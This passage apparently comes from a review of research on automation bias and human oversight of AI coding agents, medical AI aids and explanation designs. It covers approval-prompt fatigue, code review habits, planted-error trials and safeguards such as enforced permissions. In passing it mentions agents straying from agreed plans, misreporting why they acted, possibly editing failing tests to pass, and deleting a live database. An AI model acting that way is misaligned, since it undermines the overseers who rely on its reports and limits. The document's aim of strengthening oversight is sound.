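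The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and approving the command could not hurt them, so some may have read it and not cared. The decline over a session may also be partly due to who reaches the later requests, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth sooner and more often than people who read each one. The figures are good evidence that approval requests offer little protection under these conditions, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a command aimed at the company's live database.

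Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. The 97 percent therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

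A second Anthropic study drew on millions of interactions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps and let the agent keep working, for more than 40 minutes in the longest sessions. They also interrupt it more often than newcomers do, especially during complex tasks. This could be a better use of attention than approving every step. It works for mistakes that look unusual as they happen, but the defective billing code looked normal.

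### What developers look at instead

Few developers seem to watch an agent work. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used agents every day, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers said they rarely monitored an agent during a run, and most said they never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Because they were describing their own habits, the study is better evidence of what developers think they do than of how many errors they catch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

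Their reasons make sense. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch. Stepping in halfway also did little good. One developer found that correct information did not get an agent that had gone wrong back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. If people can't usefully correct a process while it is running, watching it mostly helps them learn sooner that it has failed.

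The developers put their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its output afterwards. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change even a font size, and others complained that they had to review everything again after each correction by the agent, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

To cope, several of them judged the work by the plan. One said that "the only thing that matters is the end", looked at the plan, and did not care what the agent did in between. This fits the high rate at which Claude Code users reject plans, since plans are short and people do read them. But a plan describes only what the agent intends to do, and hundreds of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected are about agents that departed from the agreed course. Even someone who read the plan carefully may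 therefore not know what the agent did.

Other developers relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That could work with good enough tests, but the silent defects in the Python study went undetected because the checks did not cover every requirement. If the agent also writes the tests, a requirement it misunderstood when writing the code is likely to be wrong or missing in the tests too.

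Skimming was also common. One developer said they read the agent's reasoning, looked at the work that followed, and then read its closing summary to confirm that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check would catch an agent that announced one change and made another, but not one whose reasoning, work and summary were all based on the same misreading, like the agent that misread Biome's output. Another developer estimated that agents gave the wrong reason for what they had done about 10 percent of the time, and said they wrote just as confidently in those cases.

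Developers relied on the agent most in areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a sign of automation bias, though it is hard to see what else the developer could have done without learning Go. Another developer was reassured when two agents gave similar answers to the same question, although both could have made the same mistake.

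Not all of these people were careless. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on it, and another checked an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a person's. Developers checked less carefully for prototypes and demonstrations, where an error does little harm. Participants in the Python study had similar views, and one said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth more effort. Laboratory results may therefore understate how carefully people check work that matters to them.

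Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of relying on memory by observing developers at work. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, they watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. Sheridan had described the supervision of machines such as autopilots as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The developers' diagrams led the researchers to a seven-stage cycle that separates waiting from monitoring. In Reddit discussions, they also found developers who concentrated their effort on planning and passed some of the supervision to other agents.

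### The right number from the wrong flies

Checking the output can fail even when the output is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

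In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a small light was on and while it was off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the allowed margin of error, so they would have passed a test of the output alone. But the team checked its method and found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. With another set of flies, the same method could have given an answer that looked just as neat but was badly wrong.

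The team caught this because its job was to evaluate agents and it examined the records after the run. An ordinary user who gets a plausible number has little reason to check the records. The error also differs from a silent defect in code, because no test of the result would have exposed it on this data. Someone had to compare the procedure with the one the laboratory considers valid.

A researcher there, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quicker way to catch some errors in another task, classifying the movements of flies' legs. He plotted the positions of a left and a right leg over a couple of seconds. When a fly walks, the two alternate, so the lines on the plot should rise and fall in opposition, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds and relies on a fact about flies that does not come from the agent. But the plot can still look right when the agent has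 attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen if it confuses programming languages that number the first item in a list 0 with those that number it 1.

### Narration as help and as work

Norman's imaginary first officer helped the captain by commenting on his own actions. Agents now give a similar commentary unprompted, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) examines how newcomers responded to it. The 31 participants, all first-time users of agents, attempted tasks such as planning a holiday, making slides or budgeting with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most did reasonably well, since the researchers had chosen tasks they knew were feasible.

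Manus produced a log of its steps faster than people could follow. Some participants ignored pages of it and judged only the finished product. Others wanted to read it but could not pick out the important steps, because the paragraphs all looked alike and went past too quickly. One participant could not tell whether entries such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element" were jargon or a sign that something was wrong. Still others found the output exhausting, and one called it "non-stop spewing."

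Participants liked Operator's spare display, but it generally froze without a message when it ran into an error, and many did not notice that anything had failed. They blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. Operator's failures were therefore easy to miss, much as an autopilot's could be, while the other product reported so much that a failure would have been hard to pick out. Shome and colleagues did not compare how many errors people caught with each product, and the two differ in far more than the amount they write, so the study can't show which style leaves users more alert.

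The time needed to read agents' messages is easier to estimate. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read them, and would probably find the answer sooner with a list of birthplaces and a map.

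Commentary also takes time away from the work itself. In the Python study, participants spent 62 percent of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues think participants may have used the pauses to read the code, return to the requirements and work out unusual cases. They can't be sure, since a person who is not typing may be doing nothing, and eye movements did not reliably predict who would succeed. If they are right, successful checking looks like inactivity, and a stream of messages requiring a response would interrupt it.

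Commentary can also save attention, depending on what it contains. If the agent in the billing task had written, "I leave out refunds, as I do cancelled charges," anybody who had read the requirements could have spotted the defect without running a test. "I have handled refunds and cancellations" is about as long, but it would have given the reader a reason to move on. An agent could write the more useful sentence without knowing that it had made a mistake, because the sentence only describes a choice and leaves the reader to judge it.

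## Are experts and trained users less affected?

A reader can spot the billing defect from a note such as "I leave out refunds" only if they know that refunds should count. People often lump this subject knowledge together with experience of the tool and training about automation errors, but someone can have any of these without the others. For example, the developer who released a feature in Go after a month with the language may have known far more about agents than about Go.

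### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of instruction on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

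Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. The doctors could choose whether to read the advice. About 70 percent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

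Three physicians graded the answers without knowing each doctor's group. The scheme, set out beforehand in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given unaltered advice got the top diagnosis right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those given the errors.

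That last figure understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct recommendations. If those doctors did as well on that half as the first group did, they got only about 62 percent of the other half right. Giving a wrong recommendation instead of a correct one would then have prevented a correct diagnosis in roughly three cases out of ten.

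Some of that loss may not be due to automation bias. No group worked without the model, so the trial compares bad advice only with good advice. Suppose unaided doctors would have diagnosed 75 percent of these cases correctly. Of the 29 points lost, about 16 would be help the doctors did not get, and only 13 would come from their being misled. An earlier trial gives some reason to think the missing help was small. In that trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, although GPT-4 alone scored 92. But Goh's doctors had to question the model themselves, while Qazi's received finished recommendations, which may help more.

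Sánchez also points out that every doctor in Qazi's trial had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done worse or just as badly, so the trial does not measure how much the training helped. It is still good evidence that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe.

### Warnings and second crew members

Older experiments come closer to testing whether a warning helps. In one of the simulator studies in *Automation*, the experimenters told students that their computer aid could be wrong and that all the other instruments were always right. Students later followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were right when the true figure was 94, but this general distrust did not help them decide which directives to distrust.

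In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because a wrong directive gives a trained person something to check, whereas a missing alert does not. A language model can also leave out something important, even in a long answer. If it omits the right disease from a well-argued list of diagnoses, a doctor who checks every item on the list can still miss it.

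The same research tested whether a second person helps. Two-person crews followed wrong directives and overlooked events the automation had missed as often as people working alone. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent. The lack of any gain suggests that the crew members did not check independently. Both may have relied on the aid, or each on the other. The same could easily happen to two reviewers who both read an agent's summary of a code change.

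The professional pilots studied by Mosier, Skitka and Heers had more than a briefing to protect them, since they knew the aircraft and had experience with its automation. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might well both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. Presumably their knowledge of what normally accompanies a given fault led them to mistake an expectation for evidence.

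### Evidence that does not come from the system

In principle, knowledge of the subject should still protect a person against a language model's errors better than experience with the tool. Experience mainly teaches how often the tool is right. Suppose a user has learned that a model gives 90 right answers in 100. Unless accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, the user's best policy is to accept all 100, including the 10 errors.

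Now suppose the user knows enough about the subject to doubt 7 of the 10 wrong answers, but also mistakenly doubts 9 of the 90 right ones. The 84 answers the user doesn't doubt contain 3 errors, or one in 28, and the user can spend the checking time on the other 16. In signal detection terms, experience with the tool mostly changes a person's bias toward accepting answers, while subject knowledge raises sensitivity.

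Experience can also teach users where a tool tends to fail. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case will look up the next one it cites. But these lessons may stop applying when the company replaces the model, and the fluent wording gives few clues that this has happened. Subject knowledge doesn't depend on the product and didn't come from it. Orson Xu, who led a study of skin diagnosis, makes a similar point in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. He argues that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence.

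The Python study fits this argument, because the more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects and experience with agents made no detectable difference. The MIT Solve experiment also fits in its way, because experts followed GPT-4's rationales on subjective criteria just as non-experts did. Knowing about health ventures does not give an evaluator independent evidence of whether an untried one will work.

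### Breast and skin images

The clearest comparison by level of expertise predates most medical use of language models and used a fake AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

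| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, yet still rated more than half of the images wrongly. The system gave 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, an error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings, so the figures don't predict how often readers would make these errors in a clinic. They do support the idea that knowledge partly protects readers against wrong suggestions.

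Experienced readers also missed more cancers when the AI failed to flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent unaided but only 39 percent with the AI. The unaided results show that the readers had the knowledge to find most of these cancers. The study is small and the researchers had enriched the set with errors, but it shows the same weakness that training did not correct in the simulator.

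Studies with language models suggest the same, though they have some measurement problems. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 resident radiologists at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The senior residents had much lower odds of error, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents were wrong half the time, that ratio would mean senior residents were wrong about 8 percent of the time. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller.

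Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger test of people with less and more knowledge. They first asked 623 members of the public to judge from photographs whether a mole was a melanoma (a skin cancer) or harmless. An image program was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. When a language model explained the program's verdict in prose, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. When people saw only the verdict, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if it was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong.

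The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Unaided, they ranked the correct disease first 11.5 percent of the time. The program's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall".

The evidence for a firewall is weaker than that phrase implies. Physicians who are right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI have very little accuracy to lose, even if wrong suggestions sway them. The study also counts people as deferential if they were right only where the program was right. A physician with average accuracy would miss two photographs in a row about 78 percent of the time without AI, and so could be counted as deferential just for not knowing the answers. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical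 students, who relied on the program more, whether or not it was right. That comparison is more useful because both groups did the same task, though students who merely knew less would also look more deferential.

Physicians were more often counted as deferential when they saw the program's verdict before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest, at 19 points, among those who also read a language model's explanation. This result is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task. If it holds up, doctors' knowledge protects them best when they form their own view first. That would also help explain the results for Qazi's doctors, who presumably knew enough to spot the planted errors but could read the recommendation before they had thought the case through.

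Knowledge may also lead users to reject correct advice. Goh and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that their physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test this. Still, experts who resist a model's errors by trusting their own judgment will sometimes resist its corrections as well. When the model outscores its users, this could do more harm than trusting it too much.

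### Whether long use wears the knowledge away

If knowledge is the better protection, it matters whether people keep it while a system does the work. Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade from lack of use. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence on whether this happens, Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy in four Polish centres.

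Budzyń and colleagues studied centres that had introduced a program that marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 6-point difference (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

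The study did not randomize the endoscopists or the periods, so a change in patient mix or season could explain part of the fall. Even if the program caused it, the endoscopists are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that could disappear after a few weeks without the program. The study did not follow them long enough to show whether it did.

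A language model takes over more of the work than a program that marks spots. It can list the possible diagnoses, weigh the findings and write the reasons. Doctors need to practice this work themselves to stay able to judge such lists. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may weaken these skills, but the papers it cites on premature acceptance of a model's answers are mostly opinion pieces and surveys.

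In the earlier example, a gradual loss might leave the user doubting only 4 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 7. Of the 87 answers that raised no doubt, 6 would then be wrong, about one in 15. The user could not notice the change from their own impressions, because the extra errors would no longer look odd to them.

The Polish study could use the endoscopists' earlier results as a baseline because they had learned to find adenomas by themselves. Trainees who have diagnosed every case with a model open have no such baseline, so researchers would have to compare them with trainees who learned without a model.

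## Which designs and working practices reduce these errors?

Doctors in Qazi's study were still susceptible to planted errors after twenty hours of training, and expert knowledge gives only partial protection. Designers and managers can also change the tool or the order in which people work with it. Such a change is worth making if people accept fewer wrong outputs, still accept the right ones, and don't spend more time and effort than they would have lost to the errors. Counting accepted errors alone is not enough, because a person who rejected every output would never accept a wrong one.

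Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, nearly half of whom were in a single study. Most of the aids gave a label, score or recommendation and did not converse. Explanations often made an aid more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Some explanations were too complex to take in or too simple to reveal an error.

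In the experiments that Romeo and Conti describe, people who put more effort into checking did better. In one, 93 people chose among job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling them that the system could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. Similarly, accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots. The size of the benefit from checking is uncertain because Romeo and Conti do not pool the results, and because careful people may both check more and decide better.

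### Partial and varied explanations

Full explanations may reduce these errors more than partial ones, even though an unfinished explanation might prompt readers to think more. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network of points and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one.

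This is what one would expect if the effort of checking matters most, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argued from their maze experiments. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up the lengths of its links, so a full explanation saves work, and a partial one leaves some of that work to the user. Partial explanations might do better where the full version mainly persuades, as with an argument that a model writes after choosing its answer, but the path and spelling tasks don't test this.

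Another idea is to vary what the explanation is about. In an experiment reported by Romeo and Conti, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation, and the variety did not help them detect wrong recommendations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried explaining the system's uncertainty instead of its verdict. The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the doctoral thesis of Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers.

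The 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as its construction took. A language model judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong half the time. Participants could use its verdict or "do more research". One group read reasons for the verdict, a second read about the passages in the source documents that had made the model more or less certain, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. All participants could open the two source documents on the same screen.

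| What people read | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect which verdicts people used. Sensitivity, calculated as before, was about 1 in all three groups, far higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions. Both kinds of explanation led people to open less of the evidence. Their decisions were not measurably worse, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of a few points.

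Warren and colleagues credit the evidence for people's success. That is plausible, since all but three participants opened some of it, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. In an early trial that simply asked whether a claim was true, people also often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it.

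The certainty percentages did not help. People used 62.6 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty did not predict correctness. Participants also looked for signs of reliability in the documents, whose sources the researchers had removed, and some treated statistics as such a sign. This habit is dangerous because a language model can easily supply statistics.

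### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that the usual remedies explain only the machine's own choice and do not help with the alternatives. He proposed evaluative AI, a system that makes no recommendation. A doctor considering two diseases can ask it for the evidence for and against each, then decide.

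Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for house prices. It calculates how strongly each feature of a house supports each possible answer:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the answer is right ÷ probability of the feature if it is wrong)

For example, if a poor location is three times as common among cheap houses as among others, its weight for the answer "low price" is log 3, or about 1.1. A feature that is rarer among cheap houses has a negative weight and counts against that answer. The system adds up the weights for each answer, which assumes that the features are independent.

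In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The table shows the share of judgments that matched the model's prediction. Approximate sensitivity and bias can be calculated from these shares with the usual formulas. The second and third groups never saw the predictions, so their figures reflect agreement more than acceptance.

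| What people saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Sensitivity | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding the evidence on the other prices restored most of the agreement with right predictions and none of the agreement with wrong ones. Each group took about 18 minutes.

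Those gains depend on how often the model is wrong. People who saw the evidence on all three prices matched right predictions 6.6 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction, and wrong ones 20.6 points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, showing the evidence is better only when the model is right less than about 76 percent of the time. This figure is an upper limit, because a person who avoids the model's wrong price may still choose the other wrong one.

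Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI, which let people call up evidence on both sides of a question. The model was right about 75 percent of the time. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Their score was the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. People who could call up the evidence scored 0.230, people with no help 0.200, and people with only a recommendation 0.173. These differences were within chance, and the scores were noisy because each person made only four estimates. Estimates with the evidence also took longer, about 52 seconds each compared with 41 for the recommendation alone.

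The two experiments also differed in presentation. Le and colleagues put evidence on the screen, while Kornowicz's participants had to press a button to see each side, and only 57 of 91 did so in every round. In describing afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the person's characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who had worked without help. They seem to have thought less about the case itself, although Miller's proposal was meant to keep people thinking about it.

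Evidence can also mislead people even when a system makes no recommendation. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the true answer was high. A person can at least inspect the calculation behind the weights given to the evidence. A language model that writes the case for each side may base both on the same misreading, and its strong wording does not mean the evidence is strong.

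### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a decision so that people think about it before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine and tested three versions with 199 people, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. In the second, they had to wait for it. In the third, they chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion.

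People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and according to Romeo and Conti they performed about equally well with either when the suggestion was right. But people disliked the designs and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its tools by user satisfaction would probably have dropped the versions that worked. The benefit went mainly to people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy demanding thought.

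Later results were mixed. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people judged a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's judgment first were more likely to make the same errors. Cabitza and colleagues compared both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's advice first made the doctors more accurate overall but also more likely to follow its wrong advice. Doctors who judged first tended to keep their own view when the AI disagreed, and when it agreed, they later came to trust it too much.

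Le and colleagues cite studies that found the same drawback among radiologists. Those who judged first made less use of advice that was more accurate than they were. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern among the students who solved picture puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a student would switch to a conflicting answer fell by about 42 percent. Holding firm helps if the confident students are right, but the analysis was exploratory and did not establish whether they were.

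Deciding before seeing the system's advice helps people who know enough to form a useful first opinion more than it helps people who would be guessing. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, for example, deferred less when they diagnosed first. Explanations can still sway people who decide first, as Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment showed.

In another experiment in the review, Cao and colleagues varied how much time 40 people had before and after seeing the AI's advice. More time to study the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgment, and less time afterwards drew them towards the AI's answer. A tool that makes people wait for advice could lose the benefit of the wait if it then hurries their final decision.

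Most of these experiments lasted one session. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have tested forcing functions mainly as short interventions and don't know whether the effects last. By the hundredth case, people may type anything into the "your answer first" box. Sending them only the cases where the system is uncertain could save their attention, but this works only if its uncertainty is a better guide than the percentages in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

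### Checks that do not come from the agent

A person who hands a programming job to an agent can't write the program first for comparison, but they can write down what the program should do in a few cases or look at records the agent did not produce. Researchers have tested some of these measures on people, while others are inferred from cockpits and control rooms.

| Measure | Published evidence from people |
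|---|---|
| Display of the state of single machine components | Licensed reactor crews performed better in two experiments; the benefit did not reappear with an agent |
| Display of a language-model agent's permissions and environment | None known; reasoned from cockpit mode displays |
| Preview of each command before it runs | 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a planted dangerous command |
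| Log kept by the software around the agent | None known; Yang and colleagues tested a log-reading program, not people |
| Tests written before the agent starts | None known as a remedy for automation bias |
| Second checker with the same information | Two-person simulator crews did no better than one person |
| Second checker with different information | None known; reasoned from the failure of the crews |

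Writing tests beforehand resembles deciding first. Before asking for the billing program, a user could note that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. This expected total comes from the requirements, so comparing the program's output with it would reveal the missing refunds, whatever the agent writes about them. In the Python study, most people who missed a defect had never checked for a relevant risk. Users who list their checks in advance would choose which risks to test before finished code or a passing check suggests that the work is done.

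Writing tests takes a few minutes per task, and the tests cover only the cases their writer thinks of. If a user forgets about refunds, a program that handles them wrongly can still pass every test. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests, since it could change a failing test to make it pass.

A log is independent only if the software around the model writes it and the agent can't alter it. A complete log is too long to read, but software can use fixed rules to pick out entries such as changes to files outside the agreed folder, failed commands, and any contact with the live database. Condensing information can lead people to check less, however. In the study with job candidates, people spent less time checking when the dashboard reduced each candidate to a single score, although their decisions were no worse.

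A permissions display should show the settings that the software enforces. It might show "can edit: project folder; database: LIVE", and change colour when either setting changes. Such a display would probably give only limited help, since the Asiana crew missed a mode change despite having a similar display in the cockpit.

Enforced limits work even when nobody notices a mistake. If the agent has no credentials for the live database, a user who is confused about the mode won't lose the data in it, which is why Replit separated its development and live databases. Software could also enforce instructions given in conversation. When a user writes "leave the payments folder alone", the program could offer to block writing to that folder and then display the block. This would make the agent less flexible, because it will sometimes have a good reason to edit the folder and will have to ask.

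A second checker adds little if both checkers read the same summary. A team could give the reviewer the requirements and the code changes but hold back the agent's description until the reviewer has noted any concerns. Someone else could run the program on real invoices without reading the code or the description. That way, an error in the description can't influence what either of them first finds. Reviewing code without a good description takes longer, so teams might reserve this practice for changes that could do serious harm.

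### When to ask for approval

Anthropic's figures suggest that when an AI system asks permission before every command, people stop reading the requests or switch them off. The alternative is to ask only before irreversible steps.

Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, and one near the end would wrongly delete customer records. If the software asks the user to approve every command, the harmful one comes late, when only about 5 percent of Anthropic's testers refused one. If it asks only about the five commands it classes as irreversible, the user has seen few requests, and the refusal rate may be closer to the 17 percent for the testers' early requests. Asking selectively then stops more of these harmful commands as long as the software recognises at least about 30 percent of them as irreversible. At 10 seconds a request, it also takes the user 50 seconds instead of nearly 17 minutes.

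More than four in five dangerous commands would still get through, so neither rule is enough by itself. The comparison also uses figures from an experiment that compared early requests with late ones, not the two rules. People might read rare requests more carefully than these testers did, or they might assume that a system that seldom asks has already checked everything else. Randomly assigning users to the two rules and planting the same dangerous commands in both groups would settle this.

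Whether a step is reversible depends on the context as much as on the command. Deleting a file is harmless if version control holds a copy, but sending an email, making a payment or publishing a password can't be undone. The software therefore has to check for itself which database the agent is connected to and when the last backup ran, rather than rely on what the agent reports. Backups, like the one that saved Lemkin's data, also make more steps reversible, so the software has fewer questions to ask.

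An approval request should state the action's consequence using facts from the system itself. A user who reads "this will delete 1,206 records from the live customer database" can decide without knowing the command language. If the request instead gives only the agent's reason, such as "cleaning up old test data", and the agent has mistaken the live database for a test one, the request may falsely reassure the user. The software could display both, with the facts first and the agent's reason labeled as the agent's.

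Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, so it may be better to ask for their judgment on plans. Software could enforce a plan by letting the agent edit only the files the plan names and asking the user about any others. The user would then get few questions unless the agent departed from the plan.

Anthropic has instead made an automatic check the default for most requests. Unlike people, it doesn't tire after 50 requests. But like any model that judges another, it may make the same mistakes as the agent. The company's figures on inattentive users don't measure how often the automatic check is wrong.

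### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

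"High-risk" covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It would usually not cover a general coding agent. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

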